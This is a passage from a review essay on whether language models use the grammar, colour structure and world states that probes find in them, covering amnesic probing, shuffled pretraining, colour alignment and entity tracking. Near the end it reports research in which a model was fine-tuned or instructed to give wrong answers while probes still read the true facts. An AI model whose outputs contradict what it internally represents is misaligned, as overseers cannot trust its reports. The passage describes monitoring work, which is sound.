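| Named entities (19) | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest case is coarse parts of speech. Deleting the directions that encode them lowered BERT's accuracy by 24 points, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by between two and three. The errors were also consistent with a loss of part-of-speech information. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". Of 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation,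 BERT put a noun or verb in 200 before the deletion and in 3,982 after it.

By contrast, deleting information about phrase boundaries hardly affected BERT's word prediction, although a probe could find them with about 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. When the words were visible, BERT did slightly better without this information. Across the six properties in that setting, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was 0.085, close to zero.

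I would not lean on that correlation, though.

Six properties are enough to reveal only a very strong relation. The measure of importance is also flawed, because in both settings the properties rank in exactly the same order by drop in accuracy as by number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties by importance for this reason. The most extreme case is dependency labels with hidden words, where the procedure removed 820 directions from activations that have only 768 numbers. Both the targeted and the random removal therefore left nothing, so their results could not differ.

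### A more precise deletion

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the test with visible words and two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection needs no probe. To delete the distinction between determiners and other words, it subtracts the average activation of all other words from that of all determiners and removes the resulting direction. For 12 parts of speech, it removes 12 directions instead of 240. LEACE removes just as few directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

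In the table, the figure in brackets is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. BERT got 94.1% of the words right before any removal.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

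With repeated probes, random deletion now did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. This is probably because deleting 779 or 765 random directions erases all or nearly all of a 768-number activation, while the directions that successive probes find partly overlap. With the newer methods, random deletion hardly affects BERT, while targeted deletion lowers its word-prediction accuracy by between 4 and 29 points. BERT's word predictions therefore depend on the directions that carry grammatical labels, but removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by closer to 10 points than the 87 that Elazar and colleagues first measured with visible words.

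Even this is weaker evidence about grammar than it seems, because little computation remains in the last layer except choosing a word. If the output layer decodes an activation as "the", a probe will also classify it as a determiner, whether or not BERT had already computed that the sentence needed one. Deletions in earlier layers are more informative.

Elazar and colleagues also tested deletions at individual layers. With hidden words, deleting coarse parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes read them well only towards the top. After a deletion at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% for guessing, so BERT recovered little of the information. Deleting phrase boundaries had some effect at layers 5 to 7, which suggests that BERT had finished using them before the last layer. The layers where a probe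 reads a property most easily are therefore not always the layers where the model needs it.

A gentler intervention changes a property instead of deleting it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe for subject-verb number on an older type of language model, then nudged the model's activations in the direction that improved the probe's answer. The model's predictions in general barely changed, but it did better on sentences designed to test agreement. This is close to what we would expect if the model used information about number for agreement and little else.

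### Training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) removed grammar from the training text instead of the trained model. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on altered versions of 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In one version, they shuffled the words in every sentence so that none kept its place. From "late arrived letters the", a model can learn that letters and arriving go together, but not that the subject comes before the verb. Other versions kept runs of two, three or four words intact. The most extreme version drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words tend to occur together.

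Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on labelled examples of a task in normal word order. The tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests at the time, and from PAWS, in which the model must judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. They also trained multilayer probes to recover dependency links. To test verb agreement without any probe or fine-tuning, they hid the verb in sentences with a noun between subject and verb, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the singular or the plural form.

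| Training text | Inference (GLUE) | PAWS | Dependency probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Runs of four words kept | 83.8 | 94.3 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| All words shuffled | 82.6 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

On average, full shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on the tasks measured by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the success of BERT-type models comes mostly from co-occurrence statistics rather than from learning the steps of a traditional grammar pipeline. The models learned some of the word-order information that the tasks require during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks.

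The last column complicates their conclusion. Guessing would score 50%, and the model trained on normal text got 91% while the fully shuffled one got 59%. RoBERTa had learned something about agreement from normal text that it could not learn from co-occurrence, yet scores on the standard tasks hardly reflected the difference. The dependency probe was also a poor detector. It recovered 80% of the links from a model that had never been trained on a real sentence, so Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes fully applies here.

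### Traces of order in the shuffled models

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models had not lost word order altogether. They gave the models normal sentences and trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the probe scored 80% on the normal model, 72% on the fully shuffled one, and 50% on a model that received no position information. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model that receives position information, so it is hard to say how much of the 72% came from training.

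Their explanation of where the order came from is more convincing. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If "catapult" becomes "cata" and "pult", the two pieces stay side by side in the right order, and a model can learn from millions of such cases that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

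Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models to separate these influences. Models trained on text shuffled after words were split into subwords still retained some information about word order, though less. This information disappeared when the researchers drew words from the whole corpus regardless of sentence length, and returned when short and long sentences had different vocabularies. Some words are typical of short sentences, and that alone gives a model a little information about their likely positions.

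They also tried harder tasks, including the Winograd schema, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Sid and Mark are equally plausible people to explain things, so only word order shows who explained what to whom. Full shuffling lowered the score on this task by 10.6 points, leaving the model no better than the one without positions. On WinoGrande, a larger set of such problems, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Across the tasks that depended most on context, scores fell by an average of 8.1 points.

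A model can get most of a high GLUE score with hardly any syntax, so a high score is poor evidence either that it has learned syntax or that it has not. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) gives one reason why order matters so little on these tests. A trained language model can usually put loose words back into a likely order, as a person could with "bone", "dog", "ate" and two copies of "the", and its GLUE score then drops little or not at all. But the model had to learn that order from normal text. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled models on word analogies, again found only slight differences, and noted that the competing explanations had not been widely validated.

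### Verb constructions in newer models

BERT is an old, small model, but it is just as unclear whether its successors use the grammar that probes find in them. Wang and colleagues trained a grammaticality probe on some of these newer models, but, as with BERT, the probe's accuracy measures only what the activations encode.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) offers a different kind of causal evidence. English speakers accept "She gave the library the books" but not "She donated the library the books", although nobody tells them that the second is wrong. According to one theory, statistical preemption, they learn this by often hearing "donated the books to the library" where the other form would also have worked. Guo and colleagues measured how much less probability 14 models assigned to the unusual form than to the usual one, in bits per word. For the 7-billion-parameter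 version of Llama-2, the gap correlated at 0.79 with human preferences across 80 verbs.

To test the cause, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 5,000 sentences in which they had changed how often ten verbs appeared in each form. Tripling the frequency of the usual form widened the gap by 0.73 bits, and making both forms equally common narrowed it by 0.43 bits. Verbs with balanced data hardly changed. Tripling the frequency of the unusual form narrowed the gap by only 0.29 bits, which they took as support for preemption over a simple effect of frequency. They conceded that the model's original training could also explain the asymmetry, because the usual forms already dominated that text.

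This experiment shows that the statistics of the training text shape a model's grammatical preferences. It does not show whether the model uses the grammatical information it encodes, because Guo and colleagues changed the training text and did not intervene on the model's activations. A model could acquire the same preferences by storing a separate preference for each verb or by forming a general category of verbs that sound unnatural in the construction. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to find such a category inside the model, edit it, and check whether the model's preferences change for verbs that weren't used to find it.

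## Colour terms and the layout of perceived colour

A model could encode grammar perfectly and still have learned nothing about what sentences describe. Colour words allow a more direct test, because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared such measurements with the vectors that BERT and two similar models compute for colour words.

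### Two ways to compare words with colours

CIELAB is a standard system that gives every colour three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB approximates how different they look to a person.

The colour words came from an earlier experiment in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour chips, using one word for each. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common words, including "red", "blue", "maroon", "olive" and "lavender". They placed each word in CIELAB by averaging the coordinates of all the chips given that name.

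They also needed one vector per word, but a language model computes a different vector for a word in each sentence. So they put each colour word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", and averaged the resulting activations. The sentences mentioned many kinds of objects that come in many colours, so that no object would favour a particular colour word. They used the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT trained to detect words that another network has swapped in.

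The first measure, representational similarity analysis, involves no training. For each pair of words, Abdou and colleagues computed how strongly the two vectors correlate and how similar the two colours look. They defined the colour similarity as exp(−0.001·d²), where d is the CIELAB distance. It is 0.90 at a distance of 10, 0.08 at 50 and almost zero at 100, because beyond some distance two colours look entirely different.

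They then checked whether the two sets of similarities have the same order. For example, purple looks more like violet than like olive, so the comparison counts as an agreement if the vector for "purple" is also closer to the vector for "violet" than to the one for "olive". Kendall's τ is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so a τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of the comparisons agree, ignoring ties.

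The second measure uses a linear probe to predict a chip's three coordinates. A chip has no word vector of its own, so Abdou and colleagues gave it a weighted average of the vectors for the names people gave it. If 30 people called a chip "blue" and 21 called it "turquoise", its vector would be (30·blue + 21·turquoise)/51. The score, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, is the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains on new chips, minus the share it explains when the coordinates are randomly shuffled among chips.

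### Scores and baselines

The table shows results from each language model's best layer, with the colour words in the controlled sentences. The baselines are fastText static word embeddings and vectors that record which words tend to appear within one, two or three words of the colour term.

| Vectors | Similarity comparison (τ) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.77 |
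| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Neighbours within one word | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Neighbours within two words | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Neighbours within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Abdou and colleagues concluded that language models encode the layout of colours markedly better than simple co-occurrence statistics do. The first measure gives little support for this, because FastText does as well as the language models even when each is represented by its best layer. RoBERTa did reach 0.33 when given the colour words on their own, but its average across layers in that condition was only 0.02.

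On the linear map, the language models are ahead by four to eight points, but the high scores themselves are weak evidence that the words are arranged like colours. There are only 18 words, and each vector has about a thousand numbers, so a linear map can send each word to almost any point in colour space, whatever their original layout. A new chip is represented as a mixture of the same 18 words, so it will land in roughly the right place as long as people name colours consistently. Even 18 arbitrary vectors would probably score well. BERT's results for isolated words fit this explanation. The average τ across layers was 0.01, so the words were hardly arranged like colours, yet the linear map still averaged 0.73. Swapping the chips' coordinates doesn't control for this, because it also destroys the link between names and colours.

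The similarity comparison is therefore the better evidence, and it shows a real but coarse resemblance. In both CIELAB and BERT, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender", "pink" and "orange", while "aqua", "olive", "black" and "gray" are among the furthest away. The order within these groups did not match consistently. The resemblance grew with model size, from a τ of 0.08 for the smallest BERT tested to 0.16 for BERT-base and 0.24 for BERT-large.

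Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow aligned better than blues and greens. Earlier research had found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds more often cool. Abdou and colleagues suspect that this bias affects how people write about colours, which in turn affects the vectors.

They also examined how a word's use in web text related to its alignment. Words that often occurred in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", aligned worse. Words aligned better if they appeared in more varied grammatical roles and more often directly modified a noun. Appearing more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference.

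These are correlations across 18 words, but together with the fastText score they make the result weak evidence that language models learn more than co-occurrence. The result is better evidence that co-occurrence itself contains a rough map of perceived colour. For colour, then, a model can learn something about what words describe by learning which words go together. Sceptics who say that models learn only which words go together assume this is impossible. Abdou and colleagues point to research on people blind from birth, who also have a good grasp of which colours are similar.

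Whether BERT uses this layout when it predicts words remains open, because Abdou and colleagues did not edit the vectors.

### Green bananas

In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". People rarely state the obvious, a tendency known as reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models inherit this bias.

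Researchers asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They then had 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another relative of BERT) complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and compared the probabilities the models gave the 11 colour words with people's ratings. They also counted how often each colour word came directly before the object's name in Google Books. The models' answers correlated at about 0.63 with these counts but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the best model gave the right colour 43% of the time, while picking the colour with the highest count was right 44% of the time.

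This does not contradict the alignment that Abdou and colleagues found, because they tested how colour words relate to each other, not which colour goes with which object. The words "violet" and "purple" appear in similar sentences whether or not anyone reports the colour of aubergines. A model can therefore have vectors for "yellow" and "green" in the right places relative to other colours and still complete the banana sentence with "green". Abdou and colleagues also deliberately chose objects without a typical colour, which keeps this kind of error out of their measurements.

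Paik and colleagues concluded more broadly that training on text alone inherently limits language understanding. Results from larger models soon weakened the case for this. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same 521 objects, with five solved examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 chose the most typical colour for 63% of the objects and the largest PaLM for 65%, compared with 36% for the Google Books counts. For objects with a single typical colour, where reporting bias should do the most harm, the two models scored 82% and 81%. From the smallest to the largest GPT-3, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.25 to 0.62, while the correlation with the counts levelled off at a little under 0.6.

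So the large models did more than repeat the colour that most often comes right before "banana". They may still have relied on less local text statistics. Liu and colleagues noted that a longer passage might mention an object's usual colour, and that larger models might remember such passages better. The word "most" in the prompt might also steer a model towards sentences about what is typical.

### Directions and colours from a few examples

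Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could connect its words to a small world after seeing only part of it. They represented a world as a grid of zeros with a single 1 and labelled it with a direction, such as "northeast", based on where the 1 was. For colours, they paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, giving the models examples in the prompt with no further training.

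In one test, the prompt showed only some compass directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to label others, such as south and west. In the colour version, the prompt showed the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as the reds, and the model had to name colours from other regions.

GPT-3 might have read many tables of colour codes during training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If the examples call the right side of the grid "north" and the bottom "east", then the left side must be "south". The usual map directions are then wrong, but the relations between the directions still hold. In a third version they assigned the names at random, which destroys these relations as well.

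| Test for GPT-3 | Original (%) | Rotated (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions from the prompt, new grids | 43 | 46 | 18 |
| New compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours from a new region | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| Colours held out at random | 42 | 41 | 14 |

Rotation made almost no difference, while random names lowered the scores sharply. The GPT-2 models scored about 13%, the rate expected from guessing among the eight directions. GPT-3's wrong answers for colours tended to be near misses, such as "wine" for "dark red".

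*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain success in the rotated worlds. That is right for a table memorised in training, but the colour task allows another shortcut. The scoring accepted part of a name, so "blue" counted as correct for "navy blue", and "blue" was always among the examples. A model could have many answers marked correct by copying the name of the example with the closest code. This would work equally well in a rotated world, because rotation preserves distances. When Patel and Pavlick required the full name, GPT-3 got 19% of the colours right, compared with 8% in the random world.

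The results for new compass directions are harder to explain in this way, because the examples didn't include the right word. But when the examples covered only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 labelled northeast and the other combinations correctly just 12% of the time.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes the colour results to suggest that GPT-3's representations of colour terms have nearly the same geometry as RGB space. However, Patel and Pavlick tested only the model's answers, not its activations. Good answers suggest that the model uses some information about how the words relate, but do not show where it stores that information or in what form. Poor answers are also hard to interpret. BERT-base correctly named at most 10% of the colours from a new region, even after training on the examples, although Abdou and colleagues had found some alignment in its vectors.

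Newer models do much better on grids. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) found in *Grid Spatial Understanding* that most models grasp basic grid concepts but struggle with directions relative to an agent inside the grid. The latest models could solve the paper's tasks, though they might still fail on harder variants.

### Almost a million colour names

Eighteen common words are a small and easy sample of how people talk about colour. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, repeated the alignment test on 953,522 pairs of colours and descriptions from a website where users invent names for colours. They scored each description for concreteness ("red pine brown" gets 4.3 out of 5, "mysterious skyscape" 1.9) and for subjectivity ("mathematically perfect purple" gets the maximum).

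Alignment was low for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. FastText was again a strong baseline. For BERT, the linear map scored about 0.40 on descriptions that contain a colour word and 0.38 on the rest. The descriptions test the linear map more strictly than the colour chips do, because a probe cannot place hundreds of thousands of different descriptions at arbitrary positions.

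Loyola and colleagues suggested that models may need grounding, meaning some contact with actual colours, to handle abstract and subjective names. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that nobody could say with confidence which colour a stranger meant by a name like "mysterious skyscape". Without scores from people who see colours, it is unclear how much better a model could have done.

In the second experiment, the models filled in the comparative between two descriptions, as in "Rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", where the answer is "darker". They did surprisingly well at ranking the right word near the top of 81 candidates, and subjectivity made little difference. A baseline that always ranked common words like "darker" first might also score well, so the results would need to be compared with one before they could count as evidence of a hidden colour scale.

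Larger language models have not clearly outperformed static embeddings. In a Stanford project, Xu and Chung found that colour vectors from newer language models were not meaningfully better than GloVe's, except for those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

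## Tracking objects through a short text

Colour words mean much the same from one text to the next, but the situation a text describes can change with every sentence. If a chest contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is empty, even if the text never mentions this. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models represent such changes, and presented the results as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. (This is Belinda Li, not the Kenneth Li who wrote the article in The Gradient.)

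The experiments used two models, BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which reads a text and computes activations for it, and a decoder, which uses these activations to write a continuation. Like BERT, the encoder reads in both directions, so its activations for early parts of a text can reflect later events.

### Beakers and rooms

The first dataset, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text begins with an inventory in a fixed form, followed by instructions that people wrote for pouring, mixing and draining. Here is a made-up example with three beakers:

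| Text | First beaker | Second beaker | Third beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 1 red, the third beaker has 3 yellow. | 2 green | 1 red | 3 yellow |
| Pour the red beaker into the first. | 2 green, 1 red | empty | 3 yellow |
| Mix it. | 3 brown | empty | 3 yellow |
| Drain one unit from the third. | 3 brown | empty | 2 yellow |
| Pour the last beaker into the second. | 3 brown | 2 yellow | empty |

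The word "brown" never appears in the text. A reader has to combine the inventory with the last two instructions in the right order to work out that the second beaker ends up with two units of yellow.

The second dataset comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. Each transcript describes a room and then alternates between the player's commands and the game's replies. The layout of the rooms is always the same, but the objects are in different places. Some facts remain unknown, such as whether a key fits a door the player hasn't tried.

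Li and colleagues fine-tuned both models to continue texts of each kind, without ever giving them the states as labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its activations. For Alchemy, the probe averages the activations over a beaker's entry in the inventory, such as "the second beaker has 1 red", to get a vector x. Each possible answer, such as "the second beaker has 2 yellow", also goes through the encoder and gives a vector e. The probe learns a matrix W and a vector b, and chooses the answer with the highest value of

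e · (Wx + b).

For TextWorld, the probe averages over all mentions of the object that a statement describes, or of both objects if the statement relates two, and labels the statement true, false or unknown.

The entity score is the percentage of beakers, objects or pairs of objects that the probe gets entirely right. The state score is the percentage of texts for which it gets the whole situation right.

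| Source of the answer | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
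| Always the initial state | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Pretraining on ordinary text accounts for more of the result than fine-tuning does. Without fine-tuning, T5's score on entities drops by only one to three points, while a network trained only on Alchemy texts does no better on beakers than an untrained one. Fine-tuning matters more for whole states, where T5's score on Alchemy drops from 14.3% to 4.3% without it.

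The two Alchemy scores differ so much partly because one counts each beaker separately and the other requires all seven to be right. A probe that gets each beaker right 75.5% of the time, independently of the others, would get all seven right about 14% of the time (0.755⁷).

### Combining two encodings

Li and colleagues trained separate probes on single words of the inventory to find where in the Alchemy texts the information was encoded. Words in the beaker's own entry gave the best results, especially the colour word. Probes on another beaker's entry did hardly better than always guessing the most frequent final state. In TextWorld the information was much less local. Reading an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object lowered the entity score by only one to three points. An object's last mention was more informative than its first. For T5, the state score was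 58.6% from the last mention and 51.5% from the first.

Li and colleagues built on the Alchemy result with an intervention. They wrote pairs of texts with the same inventory, one ending with an instruction to drain all of the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain all of the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the activations for the second beaker's entry in the first encoding with those from the second. No real text had produced this mixture, but if a beaker's state is encoded in its own entry, the mixture should represent both beakers as empty. The decoder should then avoid instructions to pour from, drain or mix either of them.

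With the mixed encoding, 75.4% of T5's continuations were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. BART reached 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. Even with unedited encodings, T5's continuations fit the text it had read only 93% and 87% of the time. The decoder therefore uses what the encoder stores at a beaker's entry. For this experiment, though, Li and colleagues used computer-generated instructions and models fine-tuned on them.

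### What the probe could have guessed

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that most of the answers required no tracking. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the tested beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, which a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" usually makes clear. If the worked example had four more beakers that no instruction mentioned, someone could get five of the seven right by noticing only which beakers stayed untouched and which one ended up empty.

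On these easy cases the probe scored 86.8%. On the remaining 12.4%, which require combining the inventory with the instructions, it scored 3.1%.

Li and colleagues' error analysis supports the same conclusion. When the probe on BART was wrong about a beaker, it gave the initial contents 37% of the time and "empty" the other 63%. It seems to have read little more from the activations than whether an instruction had emptied the beaker. That information alone can be enough to predict a whole state correctly, if the instructions only drained beakers completely.

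The encoder may store more than a linear probe can read. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state, it got 53.5% of whole states right, while a randomly initialised baseline got none. But a decoder is powerful enough to learn to apply the instructions itself. Hewitt and Liang had found the same problem with multilayer probes.

Kim and Schuster also objected to the intervention. The activations that Li and colleagues transplanted always came from a text in which the beaker was completely drained, so the experiment shows that the word "drain" affects the beaker's entry and the decoder's output, but not that the entry would encode "3 brown" after a pour and a mix.

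Their criticism of TextWorld was that many facts hardly vary from game to game. A chest of drawers, for example, is always in the bedroom. Always giving the most common answer from training is right 88.5% of the time, which makes T5's 96.9% less impressive. But the probe makes just over a quarter as many errors as that baseline, and it recovers the whole state 53.8% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an untrained network. TextWorld is therefore the better evidence that pretrained models encode something about the current situation, though some of what they encode may be knowledge of what these games are usually like.

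### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a new test to exclude such guesses. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains ___". The objects are everyday nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain", placed at random, so knowing where things usually belong doesn't help. No operation simply empties a box. The test measures only the model's answers, not its activations.

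GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's initial contents. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that picks objects at random from the clauses mentioning the box. After seven operations on the same box, GPT-3.5 still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the solved examples in the prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test. It did worse with instructions like "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", which requires tracking what is in Box 1, and its accuracy on these approached the baseline as the number of operations grew.

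Kim and Schuster then compared six GPT models and found that the three trained on large amounts of program code outperformed the three trained mainly on text. Code might help because programs often change the values of variables, and a model has to track these changes to predict the code. However, OpenAI had published little about these models, so they may have differed in other ways. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models, including Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma.

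After fine-tuning, T5, which was pretrained mainly on text, was almost perfect on new texts of the same kind, while the same network without pretraining mostly answered that the box was empty. When fine-tuned on texts with at most two operations, T5 still got more than 45% of the answers right on longer ones. But when the test texts were both longer and differently worded, it did no better than the baseline. Pretraining made the task learnable, but what T5 learned depended partly on the wording.

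*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes that tracking requires large models trained on code. It argues that tests using abstract boxes are a poor substitute for ordinary reading, in which people update their picture of a situation without being asked. On more natural narratives, models with under a billion parameters did far better than earlier work had suggested, while people were far from perfect. However, guesses based on what usually happens are harder to rule out with natural stories, which is why Kim and Schuster used a program to generate their texts.

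### Who lives where

A model that tracks objects must first associate each fact with the right object. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied this step in a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, and these facts stay the same throughout the text.

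When a model reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", simple linear probes can find the activations that represent names and countries. Pairing each name with the right country is harder. Earlier work had suggested that the activation for "Alice" is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the name and one that marks which pair it belongs to. The activation for "Laos" would contain a mark that matches Alice's, and the activation for "Peru" would contain one that matches Bob's.

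To find these marks, Feng and colleagues first moved the marks of Alice and Bob to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model then did no better than chance at answering who lived where. Next they searched for small changes to a name's and a country's activations that together made the right answer more likely again. Fifty directions were enough, although each activation has 5,120 dimensions. When they swapped this part of the activations between two people, the model's answers about where those people lived also switched, so the model uses this part to answer.

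The full method, called propositional probes, finds the names and facts in a text and assigns each fact to the name with the most similar mark. It was built using only template sentences, then tested on short stories and their Spanish translations. The score in the table is the number of correct statements found, divided by the number of distinct statements that are true or found by the probe. With six true statements, assigning each fact to a random person gives about three right and three wrong, for a score of 3/9, or 0.33.

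| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, misleading instruction | Asking the model, misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| English stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

When random directions replaced the fifty, the score was about a third. The fifty directions therefore supply the pairing, which static word embeddings cannot contain.

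When the misleading instruction "Always answer the opposite" came before the text, the model's answers became much less accurate, but the probes still recovered what the text had said. The probes also recovered information from Spanish texts after Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about them, scoring 0.68 while the model's answers scored 0. The model can thus represent the facts of a text correctly while its output contradicts them.

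All six statements were right in only 55% of the English stories and 26% of the Spanish ones. With three people in a text, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. The marks also partly reflect the order in which names and facts appear, although the method still grouped them correctly in a sentence like "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively".

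### Shuffles without intermediate states

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined whether models follow a sequence of changes as a reader might, by updating the situation after each one. Every step of their task reorders three or five objects. They used it as a simple stand-in for tracking anything that changes, such as a conversation, a game board or a program's variables. They trained GPT-type models (GPT-2 and Pythia) on sequences of 100 reorderings to give the order after each step.

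They found no evidence that the models updated the order step by step. Many instead combined neighbouring steps first. Suppose one step swaps the first two objects and the next swaps the last two. Together they move the first object to the end, whatever the starting order, so ABC becomes BCA. One layer can combine steps 1 and 2 and, at the same time, steps 3 and 4. The next layer can combine these pairs into groups of four, and so on. A hundred steps then need about seven layers instead of a hundred.

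Li, Guo and Andreas tested this by changing the first step of a sequence and restoring the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer. At deeper layers they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to recover the original answer, as this method predicts. The accuracy of linear probes for the resulting order also rose roughly exponentially with depth.

Other models first used a shortcut, counting the steps that take an odd number of swaps. Whether that count is odd or even rules out half of the possible final orders. These models then found the correct order among the remaining half in a similar way to the first group, but they generally did worse on longer sequences. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned.

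These experiments show what such networks can learn when researchers train them directly on the right states. Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, including Kim and Schuster, 2026) found a different method in models given the boxes test. The group trained linear probes on the last word of the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, probes identified whether an object mentioned in the text was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes also did not find running updates of individual boxes at the earlier operations. The model apparently gathers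 the relevant information only when it reaches the question.

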